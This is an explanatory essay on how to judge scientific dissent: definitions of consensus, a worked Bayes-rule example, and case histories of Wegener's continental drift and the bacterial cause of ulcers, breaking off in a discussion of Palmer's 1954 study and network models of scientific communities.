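# How often dissenters from scientific consensus turn out to be right

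## What counts as consensus, dissent and vindication

In scientific dissent, one researcher or a small group rejects something that nearly everyone else in the field accepts. A few dissenters turned out to be right. The usual examples are Alfred Wegener, who argued that continents move, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who attributed ulcers to a bacterium. Many more were wrong, and hardly anyone outside their fields remembers them.

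When someone announces that the experts are wrong about a vaccine, a diet or the age of a fossil, laypeople cannot check the claim, and reading more does not help much. *Second level evidence for future proof science* discusses the work of the philosopher of science Peter Vickers, who points out that the evidence behind an established claim is too vast and specialised for any single scientist to master, let alone a layperson. Laypeople can instead ask how often such dissenting claims have turned out to be true, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as consensus, dissent and vindication.

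### Consensus

A consensus is a claim that nearly all researchers competent on the question accept as established. Many people use the word more loosely. Flater (2024), in *Measuring social consensus*, found definitions ranging from strict unanimity to a three-fifths majority. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, works by "rough consensus", and its only numerical guidance is that 51% is too little and 99% is more than enough. *Management of B-cell lineage acute lymphoblastic leukemia* called 80% agreement among its own panel of leukaemia specialists "high" consensus. Such thresholds determine what a committee will publish, but they are weak evidence of what the world's researchers regard as settled.

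Vickers sets a stricter test in *How to identify a scientific fact* (Oxford University Press, 2022). He requires more than 95% agreement, reached through scientific work, in a community that is international, large and diverse. To try to measure such agreement, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement*, asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed, which is below the 95% threshold even though the claim is about as secure as any in modern medicine.

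Wording accounts for some of the shortfall. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed at first. When the team asked again, using a Spanish sentence that dropped "beyond reasonable doubt" and referred to what scientific evidence shows, more than 99% of 143 respondents agreed. Vickers and colleagues conclude that a solid consensus produces about 93% agreement on their survey. That seems right, and it means that comparing percentages across surveys requires reading the questions.

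A high percentage can also reflect a majority leaning rather than a settled view. In computer science, the P versus NP question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled researchers on it three times, and Hemaspaandra published the third poll in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. The share answering that P does not equal NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. But nobody has a proof, and the respondents know it. One of them, Dmytro Taranovsky, voted with the majority and added, "We fundamentally do not understand computation." The 88% is not far below the 93% in the COVID-19 survey, but the scientists in that survey considered the matter settled, while the theorists were giving their best guess. A proof that P equals NP would therefore astonish the field, but it would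 not count as overturning a consensus.

Vickers reports in *Do aliens exist* that 86.6% of 521 astrobiologists thought extraterrestrial life likely. Excluding neutral votes raises the figure to 97.8%, which is above the 95% threshold even though there is no direct evidence of extraterrestrial life.

Textbook habit is harder to tell from consensus, because everyone repeats the claim. For decades biologists wrote that bacteria in the human body outnumber human cells by ten to one. *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells in the Body* (Sender, Fuchs and Milo, 2016) traced the bacterial half of that ratio to one sentence from the 1970s, based on multiplying 10^11 bacteria per gram by a gut volume of one litre. Only the colon holds bacteria at that density, and its contents come to about 0.4 litres. The corrected count is roughly 38 trillion bacteria to 30 trillion human cells,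 which is close to one to one. The old ratio was perhaps a consensus in the sense that most biologists accepted it, but their agreement was weak evidence because they were repeating the same calculation and scarcely anyone had examined the question independently.

The word "consensus" is itself disputed. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, proposed in 2025 that scientists speak of "convergence of evidence" instead, because the public takes "consensus" to mean the result of an opinion poll. Hawks, in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, doubts that the new phrase would help. He argues that researchers in one field tend to share advisers, funders and reviewers, and so choose their tests in the same ways. If he is right, counting the scientists who agree overstates how much independent checking supports their view, and the bacterial ratio is an extreme case.

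Official guidance is distinct from scientific consensus. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended keeping peanut out of children's diets until the age of three. Chan, Abrams and colleagues (2018) note in *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* that this advice rested on expert opinion alone, with no prospective trial to support it. The academy partly reversed itself in 2008, and in 2017 new US guidelines told doctors to start the highest-risk infants on peanut as early as four to six months. This does not count as a failed consensus, because a committee's best guess in the absence of trials does not meet the definition, though it is hard to know now how many allergists in 2000 thought the question closed. Agencies also consider more than the evidence when they write guidance. According to *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, the World Health Organization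 posted "COVID-19 is NOT airborne" in March 2020 amid a global shortage of protective equipment and what looked like excessive caution in newly affected countries.

### Dissent

A dissent is a stated claim, by a researcher or a small group, that a consensus is false. Without a consensus, there is nothing to dissent from. In April 2025 astronomers reported possible signs of life on K2-18b, a planet that orbits another star. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, found that 65.3% of astrobiologists rejected the statement that scientists had probably found life there, while 28% stayed neutral. They call this "far from a (negative) consensus", so an astronomer who believes the claim is in a minority but is not a dissenter.

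Scientists whose work was ignored are often remembered as dissenters. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866 and sent the paper to botanists and institutions across Europe. According to *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth*, the only notable response came from Carl von Nägeli in Munich, who regarded Mendel's hypotheses with "mistrustful caution". *Johann Gregor Mendel* recounts that several publications mentioned the work over the next 34 years without grasping its point, until three botanists independently replicated his results. Nägeli's doubts complicate the case slightly, but one professor's doubts are not a consensus, and the rest of the field had not evaluated Mendel's claim.

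A priority dispute can be as bitter as a dissent without challenging the science. Robert Gallo's group at the US National Institutes of Health and Luc Montagnier's at the Pasteur Institute in Paris disputed who deserved credit for discovering the virus that causes AIDS. *40 years of the human T-cell leukemia virus* relates that the two groups' viruses proved to be the same one, which was named HIV in 1986. When the Nobel committee honoured the French work in 2008 and left Gallo out, the virologist Anders Vahlne objected in *A historical reflection on the discovery of human retroviruses* (2009). He argues at length about who did what and when, but the two camps agree that HIV causes AIDS.

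Gallo did dissent on an earlier occasion. Around 1980 he submitted a report of the first human retrovirus, a virus of the same broad family as HIV, and the journal's editor rejected it at once. By Gallo's account, the editor implied that "we all know human retroviruses do not exist". This is only Gallo's memory of the rejection letter, but it describes a real conflict between a specific claim and a belief the field thought settled.

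Organised denial imitates dissent. Hawks recalls how corporate interests have funded and promoted studies that contradict mainstream results, and the standard example is the tobacco industry's long campaign to make the harms of smoking seem uncertain. A dissenter wants the question answered in his favour, whereas the tobacco companies benefited for as long as it stayed open. Individuals are harder to classify, since a scientist on a company's payroll may sincerely believe what he writes, and a bad motive does not make a claim false. But counting every sponsored objection as dissent would lower the share of dissents that proved right and reveal very little about researchers who stake their reputations on a finding.

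### Vindication

A dissenter is vindicated when scientists later accept the dissenter's central claim on independent evidence. Gallo, whose central claim was that a retrovirus infects humans, is a fairly clear example of full vindication. In 1981, a Japanese group led by Yorio Hinuma reported a virus from leukaemia patients, and the following year Gallo and several Japanese colleagues showed that it was the same virus as his.

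Scientists often come to accept only part of what a dissenter said. Wegener was right that continents move, but Inside Science's *Scientific Consensus Is Almost Never Wrong — Almost* (2015) describes his theory as "not completely correct". A partial success should count as vindication if the accepted part is the central claim. However, admirers have some freedom to decide, long afterwards, which claim was central, so it is safer to identify it from what the dissenter and his critics were arguing about at the time.

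### Base rates and markers

Once the counting rules are set, the base rate is the share of dissenting claims in a defined class that turned out to be true. It is the figure to start from before considering anything particular to one claim. A new claim's reference class is the set of past claims it is grouped with to give it a base rate.

It is hard to choose which past claims to compare a new one with, as the retrovirus case shows. In the early 1970s, researchers published many reports of retroviruses in human cancers. According to Vahlne, all of them resulted from laboratory contamination or from mistaking a normal cell enzyme for a viral one. An editor who grouped Gallo's paper with those reports would have started from a base rate of zero. But Gallo had developed tests that could distinguish the viral enzyme from the cell's own. An editor who compared his paper only with claims backed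 by tests of that quality would have started from a higher base rate, but one drawn from very few cases. No formula determines the right class. A narrower class fits the new claim better, but its base rate is less reliable because it contains fewer cases.

Gallo's improved tests may be a marker, meaning a feature of a dissent that is visible before the question is settled and is more common among right dissents than wrong ones. The likelihood ratio measures how good a marker is. It is the share of right dissents that have the marker divided by the share of wrong dissents that have it.

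As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 dissenting claims are right, so the base rate is 1%. Suppose also that some marker appears in 80% of the right claims and 8% of the wrong ones. Then 8 of the 10 right claims have the marker, and so do about 79 of the 990 wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker present | 8 | 79 | 87 |
| Marker absent | 2 | 911 | 913 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

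Of the 87 claims with the marker (the top row), 8 are right, so such a claim has about a 9% chance of being right. People easily confuse this figure with the share of right claims that have the marker, which is 80%. Here that mistake would inflate the answer almost ninefold.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result more quickly in terms of odds:

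odds after seeing the marker = odds before × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 10 right to 990 wrong, or 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 8%, which is 10. Multiplying the two gives odds of 10 to 99, or 10 out of 109, which is again about 9%.

The odds form shows how heavily the result depends on the base rate. If someone counts reversed guidelines and corrected textbook habits as vindicated dissents, and the base rate rises from 1% to 10%, the starting odds become 1 to 9. The same marker multiplies those odds by 10, giving 10 to 9, so the claim now looks more likely right than wrong, although nothing about it has changed.

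A second marker with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the original odds of 10:99 to 100:99, or about even. This holds only if the two markers are independent, meaning that among both right claims and wrong ones, having the first makes the second no more likely. A post at a famous university and a paper in a famous journal, for example, tend to come together, so counting both at full strength would count some of the same evidence twice.

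Histories of vindicated dissenters can provide something like the 80%, but the 8% is harder to estimate because it requires a record of the people who were wrong, and few authors keep one. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some cases, usually the successes, are more likely to be remembered or reported.

### Believing a claim and testing it

A dissent with a 9% chance of being right is probably wrong, and nobody should believe it on that basis. It may still be worth testing if the expected return exceeds the cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a decisive test costs $1 million and that the discovery, if real, is worth $50 million. At 9%, the test returns $4.5 million on average, so a funder should pay for it. At 0.2%, roughly the chance for a claim without the marker, it returns about $100,000, so the funder should not pay for it.

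The peanut case shows that evidence can justify testing a claim before it justifies believing it. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* (Ebere-Bank, Soyemi and Arcia-Diaz, 2026) describes the observation that prompted the research. Jewish children in Britain had ten times the rate of peanut allergy of Jewish children in Israel, where infants commonly ate peanut snacks. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this was weak evidence that eating peanut early prevents allergy, but it was a strong reason to run a trial. Researchers assigned 640 high-risk infants either to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it until the age of five. Among those with no sign of sensitivity at the start, 13.7% of the children assigned to avoid peanut developed the allergy, compared with 1.9% of those assigned to eat it, which made it reasonable to believe the claim.

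András Salamon, one of Gasarch's respondents, thinks that P does not equal NP, but he aims to spend one working day in ten exploring what would follow if it did.

A contrarian AI claim is a scientific or mathematical conclusion, produced by an AI system, that contradicts what most relevant experts believe. It is unclear how far to believe such a claim, because most people who hear of it cannot check it and past human dissenters are a doubtful reference class for it. Someone also has to decide which of these claims are worth testing, because an AI system can produce them much faster than laboratories can test them.

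## Continental drift and the opinion it faced

In 1910 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener noticed on a world map how closely the coasts on either side of the Atlantic match. He later recalled in his book *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane* (The Origin of Continents and Oceans, third edition, 1922) that the idea of moving continents seemed improbable to him and he dropped it. In the autumn of 1911 he happened on a survey of the fossil evidence for a former land connection between Brazil and Africa, and he began going through the geological literature. He presented his theory in Frankfurt on 6 January 1912. An expedition across Greenland and then military service interrupted his work. He wrote the first edition of the book, published in 1915, during a long sick leave.

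### Wegener's case for moving continents

Geologists already had two rival accounts of the continents. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, describes both as versions of the theory that the Earth was cooling and shrinking. Eduard Suess, an Austrian, compared the Earth to a drying apple. He thought that parts of the crust collapsed as it shrank and became ocean floor, so land that had once linked the continents now lay under the sea. This explained why similar fossils occur in South America, Africa and India. North American geologists tended to follow James Dwight Dana, who held that the continents and oceans were permanent.

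In *Die Entstehung der Kontinente*, the printed version of the Frankfurt lecture, Wegener (1912) argued that each side had good evidence but concluded too much from it. Gravity measurements showed that the ocean floor is heavier rock than the continents, which float in it roughly as ice floats in water. A continent therefore cannot sink and become ocean floor. This counted against the land bridges, but the fossils still required some former connection between continents, which permanence could not explain. Both pieces of evidence made sense if continents could move sideways.

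He then listed geological features that continue from one continent to another. An old belt of folded mountains ends abruptly at the coasts of Ireland and Brittany, and a belt of the same age and structure ends abruptly in Newfoundland and Nova Scotia. Suess had supposed that the missing middle lay under the Atlantic, but the geographer Albrecht Penck had pointed out that it would have to be longer than the known parts.

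Wegener's best evidence was probably the debris that ice sheets left in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia in the Permian period, some 250 to 300 million years ago. The palaeontologist Ernst Koken had tried to explain these deposits with the continents in their present positions. Even with the South Pole in the most favourable place, the middle of the Indian Ocean, the ice would have reached within about 30 degrees of the equator, and the South American deposits would have been on the equator. The North Pole would have been in Mexico, where geologists had found no trace of Permian ice. With the continents joined as Wegener proposed, all the deposits lay around the southern tip of Africa, where a single polar ice cap could account for them.

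The fossils were weaker evidence for continental drift than they look. They showed that land animals and plants could once spread between continents, but a land bridge that later sank would explain that equally well. Wegener acknowledged in 1912 that the fossil questions were the same whether one believed in drifting continents or sinking bridges.

### The speed of Greenland

Wegener asked his readers to treat drift as a working hypothesis until astronomers could detect the movement by measuring longitudes, and he thought they had nearly done so. He believed Greenland had separated from Scandinavia only 50,000 to 100,000 years ago, which implied a speed of 14 to 28 metres a year. Expeditions had measured the longitude of Sabine Island, on Greenland's east coast, in 1823, 1870 and 1907. By their measurements, the island was about 950 metres further from Europe in 1907 than in 1823, an average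 of 11 metres a year.

According to Oreskes, the plates that carry the continents move 3 to 10 centimetres a year on average. Wegener's figure was more than a hundred times too high, so almost all of the 950 metres must have been measurement error. He knew that the observers had found their longitude from the Moon, an imprecise method, and that nobody was certain where the 1823 observatory had stood. He also had telegraph measurements that seemed to show North America moving away from Europe at about 4 metres a year. He admitted that none of this was proof, but thought it could hardly all be error.

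### The objections

Critics asked what could push a continent through solid rock. In 1912 Wegener had written that it was too early to analyze the causes, and had suggested treating the movements for the moment as the result of chance currents inside the Earth. By 1922 he had added a chapter on forces, including a slight push from the poles towards the equator, which the Earth's rotation exerts on floating blocks, and others that acted westward. Chester Longwell, a geologist at Yale, correctly replied that geophysicists knew of only tiny horizontal forces on the continents.

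Longwell's reply is reprinted in Krill (2011), *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century*, a self-published history by a Norwegian-based geologist who openly sides with Wegener. The book is most useful for its long extracts from both camps. In another extract, William Bowie of the US Coast and Geodetic Survey asked why the ocean floor has violent earthquakes and steep relief if it is weak enough for continents to move through. Wegener already had a partial answer. A lump of pitch shatters under a hammer but flows under its own weight if left long enough, so rock might be rigid in an earthquake and still yield over millions of years. Scandinavia is still rising after losing the weight of its ice-age glaciers, which showed that the material under the crust does flow. But this showed only that continents could move, and Wegener still had no force strong enough to move them.

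Other critics attacked the evidence itself. Charles Schuchert, also of Yale, reported that fitting the Americas against Europe and Africa left discrepancies of up to 1,500 miles. He added that the animal fossils on the two sides of the Atlantic shared no more than 5% of their species, when fossils from a single landmass should share 50 to 75%. Longwell showed that Australia fits quite well into the Arabian Sea, although nobody thought it had ever been there. Bailey Willis of Stanford argued that if South America had torn away from Africa, the stress would have broken up its eastern edge, and the coasts would no longer match.

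Critics, not all of them American, also objected to how Wegener argued. Philip Lake wrote in the British *Geological Magazine* in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause", as quoted in *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, a page from the Indian ocean-science agency INCOIS.

### The New York symposium

On the evening of 15 November 1926, the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York. Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, a Dutch geologist working for an American oil company, organised it in the hope that his colleagues would try drift as a working hypothesis. Wegener did not attend, although Krill notes that at least one historian describes him as being there.

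The association published the papers in 1928, along with contributions from Europeans who had probably not attended. Going by the abstracts, seven of the fourteen contributors opposed Wegener, and all seven worked in the United States. Five favoured some form of drift, and the other two were in between. Van der Gracht was hopeful because he saw that most of the critics objected to Wegener's version and were not opposed in principle to continents moving, even over considerable distances.

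He was too optimistic. Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, argues that the meeting mattered little compared with the 1928 volume, and that a few leaders of American geology then brought about the final rejection. In Newman's view, the last step was a pair of coordinated articles by Willis and Schuchert in 1932. They proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had risen between the continents from time to time and later subsided. This explained the fossils without requiring a whole continent to have sunk. Oreskes calls the proposal "patently ad hoc", because the only evidence for the strips was the fossil record they were meant to explain.

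### Du Toit and Holmes

The South African geologist Alexander du Toit went to South America, with money from the Carnegie Institution of Washington, to compare its rocks with those of his own country. In his 1927 report, he described resemblances that he thought favoured drift and asked for "more impartially minded persons" to check them. Schuchert reviewed the report harshly. Elsewhere, Schuchert conceded that the two continents shared some "striking similarities or identities", among them the ice deposits and several fossil reptiles, but he considered this weak evidence that they had once been joined. Du Toit published a fuller synthesis, *Our Wandering Continents*, in 1937, but Oreskes reports that it had little impact in North America.

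Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, proposed a better mechanism. He argued that heat from radioactive elements in the Earth's interior drives slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust. Hot material rises under the mid-ocean ridges and cooler material sinks at the deep trenches, carrying the continents along between them, so the continents no longer had to push through anything. Holmes had little direct evidence for this, and Longwell wrote in 1939 that the idea was "highly speculative" and open to serious objections. Geologists now accept that mantle convection moves the plates.

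### Magnetic evidence and acceptance

In the 1950s two British groups, under P. M. S. Blackett and S. K. Runcorn, began studying the magnetism of old rocks. Many rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time they formed, and that direction indicates how far they were from the magnetic pole. The magnetism of the old rocks did not point to the present poles, so either the poles or the continents had moved. At first most geophysicists preferred the explanation that the poles had moved. But a wandering pole would shift the record of every continent in the same way, and by the late 1950s comparisons with rocks from India and Australia favoured moving continents.

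The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of convection. He proposed that new ocean floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges, spreads outward and descends at the trenches. By this time geophysicists knew that the Earth's magnetic field had reversed many times. Lawrence Morley in Canada, and Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, independently combined the two ideas and predicted that the spreading floor would carry parallel stripes of rock magnetised in alternating directions. The US Office of Naval Research had been paying for surveys of the sea floor since the Second World War, and by 1966 the data had confirmed the stripes. In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, described the crust as a set of rigid plates moving over a sphere. By the early 1970s this theory, plate tectonics, was the basis of the earth sciences.

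### Was there a consensus against drift?

Europeans were divided among themselves over continental drift, according to the country-by-country review in Carozzi (1985), *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift*. Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, describes the Americans as united against drift and their European colleagues as receptive. The popular picture is of Wegener alone against all of science. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, for example, describes "blistering attacks" on an outsider.

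| Country or region | Response to drift | What influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Quick, enthusiastic acceptance | It helped explain the structure of the Alps |
| Netherlands | Enthusiastic acceptance | It helped explain the Indonesian islands |
| Spain | Positive | An early translation and receptive academics |
| Scandinavia | Supportive | Researchers concentrated on measuring drift in the Arctic |
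| Germany | Divided | Some prominent critics had theories of their own to defend |
| Austria | Rejection, later partial acceptance | Several geologists had explained the Alps by a shrinking Earth |
| France | Mostly rejection | The war had killed many geologists, and land bridges prevailed |
| Belgium | Rejection | Drift seemed incompatible with the symmetry of the Earth's surface |
| Italy | Rejection, with a few exceptions | Some called the theory an "aberration" |

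These are one historian's judgements from published writings, and some of the categories are loose. Still, they suggest that many geologists accepted drift when it solved a problem they were working on. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* makes a similar point about American geologists. Few of them did research in the Southern Hemisphere, where the evidence was best, so drift did not address the questions they were studying.

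By the strict definition, there was no consensus against drift in the 1920s. The opponents of drift did not agree on an alternative either. Willis wrote in 1910 that the permanence of the oceans was "outside the category of debatable questions", but European geologists still debated it. Scientists in the United States came closer to a consensus against drift. In 1943 the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson wrote of the "all but unanimous verdict" of his profession against it. He was a party to the dispute and was describing only palaeontologists, but other American accounts from the period give much the same impression.

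Wegener was not alone even in the United States. Reginald Daly, a professor at Harvard, defended drift in a 1926 book. Frank Taylor, another American, had published a theory of moving continents in 1910, two years before Wegener's lecture. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, traces the basic idea back to the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius, who wrote in 1596 that America had been "torn away from Europe and Africa". Krill lists about 130 authors who published on moving continents, split roughly equally between supporters and opponents. He gathered the names wherever he found them, so the proportion means little, but the more than 60 supporters show that Wegener was not the lone dissenter he is supposed to have been.

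Wegener held a minority position in a divided field and faced a strong majority in one country, not a worldwide consensus. If a base rate counts him as a vindicated dissenter by this looser standard, it must also include everyone who defied a national majority and was wrong, and there must be a great many of them.

### What was vindicated

Wegener has been fully vindicated on his central claim, that continents move horizontally over great distances. Van der Gracht asked the New York meeting to discuss this same claim, so admirers did not pick it out afterwards. The evidence that settled the question came from rock magnetism and the ocean floor, and was independent of the evidence Wegener had used. Vickers notes that instruments now detect the movement directly.

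Wegener was wrong about much else. The forces he proposed were too weak, Greenland does not move 11 metres a year, and the North Atlantic did not begin to open as recently as the ice age. Continents do not travel independently through the ocean floor, since the moving plates can include both continent and ocean floor. Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, say that his theory is, strictly speaking, not correct for that reason. Holmes deserves more credit for the mechanism than Wegener does, although Wegener's passing mention of currents in 1912 was closer to the truth than the forces he proposed later.

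### Were geologists reasonable to reject it?

A geologist could reasonably have remained unconvinced by Wegener in 1926. Wegener wanted repeated longitude measurements to confirm drift, and he suggested that a new transatlantic measurement, 20 years after the last, might already settle the matter. At 4 metres a year, the distance should have grown by 80 metres in that time, but at the true rate it would have grown by 2 metres at most. A sufficiently accurate measurement would therefore have counted against him. The forces he proposed were also inadequate, land bridges could explain his fossil evidence, and the fit across the Atlantic was rough on the maps of the time.

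The later history supports this defence, because opinion changed quickly once much better evidence arrived. In his four-volume history *The continental drift controversy*, Frankel (2012) divides the dispute into several smaller controversies and gives a chapter to the one over mechanism, from 1921 to 1951. On this view, geologists had several separate problems to resolve, so it is not surprising that they took decades. Pellegrini classes Frankel's earlier work with accounts that explain the outcome mainly by evidence and reasoning. Pellegrini thinks such accounts leave out the broader habits of thought that made a fixed or a mobile Earth seem plausible.

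Oreskes makes the best-known case on the other side. She says the usual explanation for the rejection of drift, that it lacked a mechanism, is false. Holmes's papers were widely read and many geologists thought he had found the cause, but American opposition continued. She attributes it to three commitments that had little to do with Wegener's evidence. One was the belief that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against the observations, and Wegener seemed to have started from his conclusion. Another was interpreting the past by the present, and drift implied that the present arrangement of continents was only one of many.

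The third commitment was more technical. American surveyors had predicted gravity across the United States with great precision by assuming that the crust balances at one uniform depth and that only its density varies. Drifting continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in some places more than others, which contradicted the assumption. The Americans kept the assumption and rejected drift. This commitment seems the most forgivable of the three because the model had worked very well, but its success did not show that the assumption was true.

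Still, calling the explanation that drift was rejected for lack of a mechanism "false" goes too far. Van der Gracht, who was trying to win support for drift, called the lack of a mechanism one of the most serious objections to it, and Longwell and Bowie pressed related points. Oreskes's evidence shows that a mechanism was not enough to change American minds, but not that the objection was insincere.

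The lack of a known mechanism was arguably a poor reason to reject continental drift. Van der Gracht reminded his audience that when he was a student, leading geologists had denied that huge sheets of rock could have slid over one another in the Alps. Fieldwork proved that they had, but geologists still could not explain how in 1926. If they could accept the movement of the Alpine sheets without knowing its cause, they could have done the same for continents.

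Fano and Macchia go further, using Bayes' rule to argue that the rejection was "not at all rational". They weigh several kinds of evidence, including ancient climates, fossils, matching rocks and the jigsaw fit of the continents. For each of the first three, they estimate a 90% chance of finding such evidence if the continents had moved and a 10% chance if they had not, a likelihood ratio of 9. To illustrate, a sceptical geologist might start with odds of 1 to 99 in favour of drift and consider only those three kinds of evidence. Multiplying by 9 three times raises the odds to 729 to 99, a probability of about 88%.

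That result depends heavily on the estimates. The 10% for fossils looks too low, because land bridges had been proposed to explain them. If the fossils favoured neither side, their ratio would be 1, the odds would fall to 81 to 99, and drift would have about a 45% chance. The fit of the coastlines would raise that figure and the weak forces would lower it. The different kinds of evidence are also not fully independent, as Fano and Macchia acknowledge. Reasonable geologists could have put the chance of drift above or below 50%, so the calculation does not show that the sceptics were irrational.

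Even a 10% chance of being right, let alone 45%, made drift well worth testing, which counts against the people who wanted to close the question. Some of its opponents treated it as beneath discussion. O'Hara (2018), in *Continental Drift*, quotes Willis calling the theory "a fairytale" in 1944. Krill accuses Schuchert of removing the arrows that showed which way the Permian ice had flowed from a textbook map because they supported drift. Krill inferred the motive, and he went looking for a cover-up, so the charge needs some caution. But the ice deposits were real, and the isthmuses that Willis and Schuchert proposed did not explain them.

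On balance, geologists in the 1920s could reasonably doubt continental drift but not dismiss it. Dutch and Swiss geologists were already using it in their work, and du Toit had shown that looking for more evidence took only a research trip.

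## The bacterial cause of ulcers

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Ulcers affect up to about one person in ten. In 1980 nearly all doctors blamed them on stomach acid, and medical students learned that bacteria could not grow in the stomach. Two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the trainee physician Barry Marshall, showed that a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, lives there and causes most ulcers. Medical researchers accepted this explanation about ten years after Marshall and Warren's main paper, whereas geologists took about half a century to accept continental drift.

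### The bacterial hypothesis before 1954

By 1875, researchers had seen bacteria in stomach ulcers, and some suspected that the bacteria caused the ulcers. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes how badly the early research on this idea went. In the 1900s, Turck blamed a common gut bacterium, but nobody could reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then blamed streptococci, which he thought travelled through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils, and he advised surgeons to remove the source. Later researchers could not replicate his results either, and it became clear that people with the same infections could be healthy.

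The acid hypothesis, which Karl Schwarz summed up in 1910 as "no acid, no ulcer", led to treatments. In 1943 Dragstedt and Owens introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve controlling acid secretion, and it remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Psychological explanations were popular too. The psychoanalyst Franz Alexander proposed in 1934 that ulcers came from suppressed wishes, such as a desire to be fed, and a sharp rise in ulcers among soldiers during the Second World War seemed to confirm that stress was involved.

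By 1950 many researchers thought that ulcers had several causes acting together. Sullivan and McKell expressed this as a ratio of harmful factors to the body's resistance to ulcers. They listed personality, emotional strain and heredity among the harmful factors but did not mention bacteria.

### Palmer's study and its effect

In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with digestive complaints. *H. pylori* was so common at the time that hundreds of his subjects probably carried it.

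Palmer probably missed the bacteria because of his stain. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, explain that he used haematoxylin and eosin, which shows tissue structure very well but reveals these bacteria poorly. Marshall and Warren later used a silver stain, which pathologists already relied on to find the spiral bacteria of syphilis. In a 1940 paper that Palmer cited, Freedberg and Barron had reported finding spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that his kind of stain was unsuitable.

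The usual account, which comes mainly from Marshall and Warren themselves, is that Palmer's study ended interest in the bacterial hypothesis. A history that Marshall co-wrote in 2002 blames Palmer for "the dogma that bacteria could not live in the human stomach". A 2023 medical review, *Helicobacter pylori Infection*, still attributes the loss of interest to his result.

Radomski and his co-authors tested this by examining what ulcer researchers wrote in the decade before Palmer. They searched PubMed, the main database of medical papers, for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcer. They obtained 162 of them, searched the text for words containing "bacter" or "spiroch", and read each match in context. Only four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers, and three of those merely included them in a list. By contrast, 145 papers contained the string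 "acid".

They also ran a broader search of the whole database, which covered the decade after Palmer as well.

| PubMed papers in English | 1943–1953 | 1954–1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning "peptic ulcer" | 2,579 | 3,251 |
| Also mentioning a word that begins with "bacter" | 10 | 13 |
| Also mentioning a word that begins with "acid" | 71 | 136 |
| Also mentioning "vagotomy" | 234 | 205 |

About 0.4% of the ulcer papers mentioned bacteria in each period. Most of the ten that did so in the first period were not about bacteria causing ulcers but about other topics, such as infections that follow a burst ulcer. If Palmer drove researchers away from the bacterial hypothesis, the effect does not appear in these counts.

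The search covers only papers in English, and nearly three-quarters of those on the causes of ulcers were American. It also starts in 1943, so it cannot show when researchers lost interest, or whether the hypothesis had ever been popular. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* quotes Rudolf Schindler, a pioneer of stomach endoscopy, who wrote in 1947 that nobody had convincingly proved a bacterial cause of chronic gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining) "in a single case". Palmer probably confirmed what most of his colleagues already believed.

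Šešelja and Straßer argue that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, even after Palmer's study. The silver stain was available, the weakness of the other stain had been published, and there were experiments left to do. This seems right, although Freedberg and Barron's study was small and inconclusive. The evidence in 1954 did not justify believing that bacteria cause ulcers, but repeating Palmer's work with a different stain would have required few resources.

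### Whether information can spread too fast

Palmer's study became a favourite example among philosophers who build computer models of scientific communities. In a typical model, simulated scientists choose between two theories, test whichever currently looks better and share the results with their contacts. If everyone is in contact with everyone else, one misleading result can turn them all away from the better theory at once, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. With fewer contacts, some scientists never see the misleading result and keep working on the better theory.

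In a 2010 discussion of ulcers, the philosopher Kevin Zollman wrote that Palmer's study "was too influential". In his view, each researcher was sensible to trust a large study, but the community as a whole was still wrong for thirty years.

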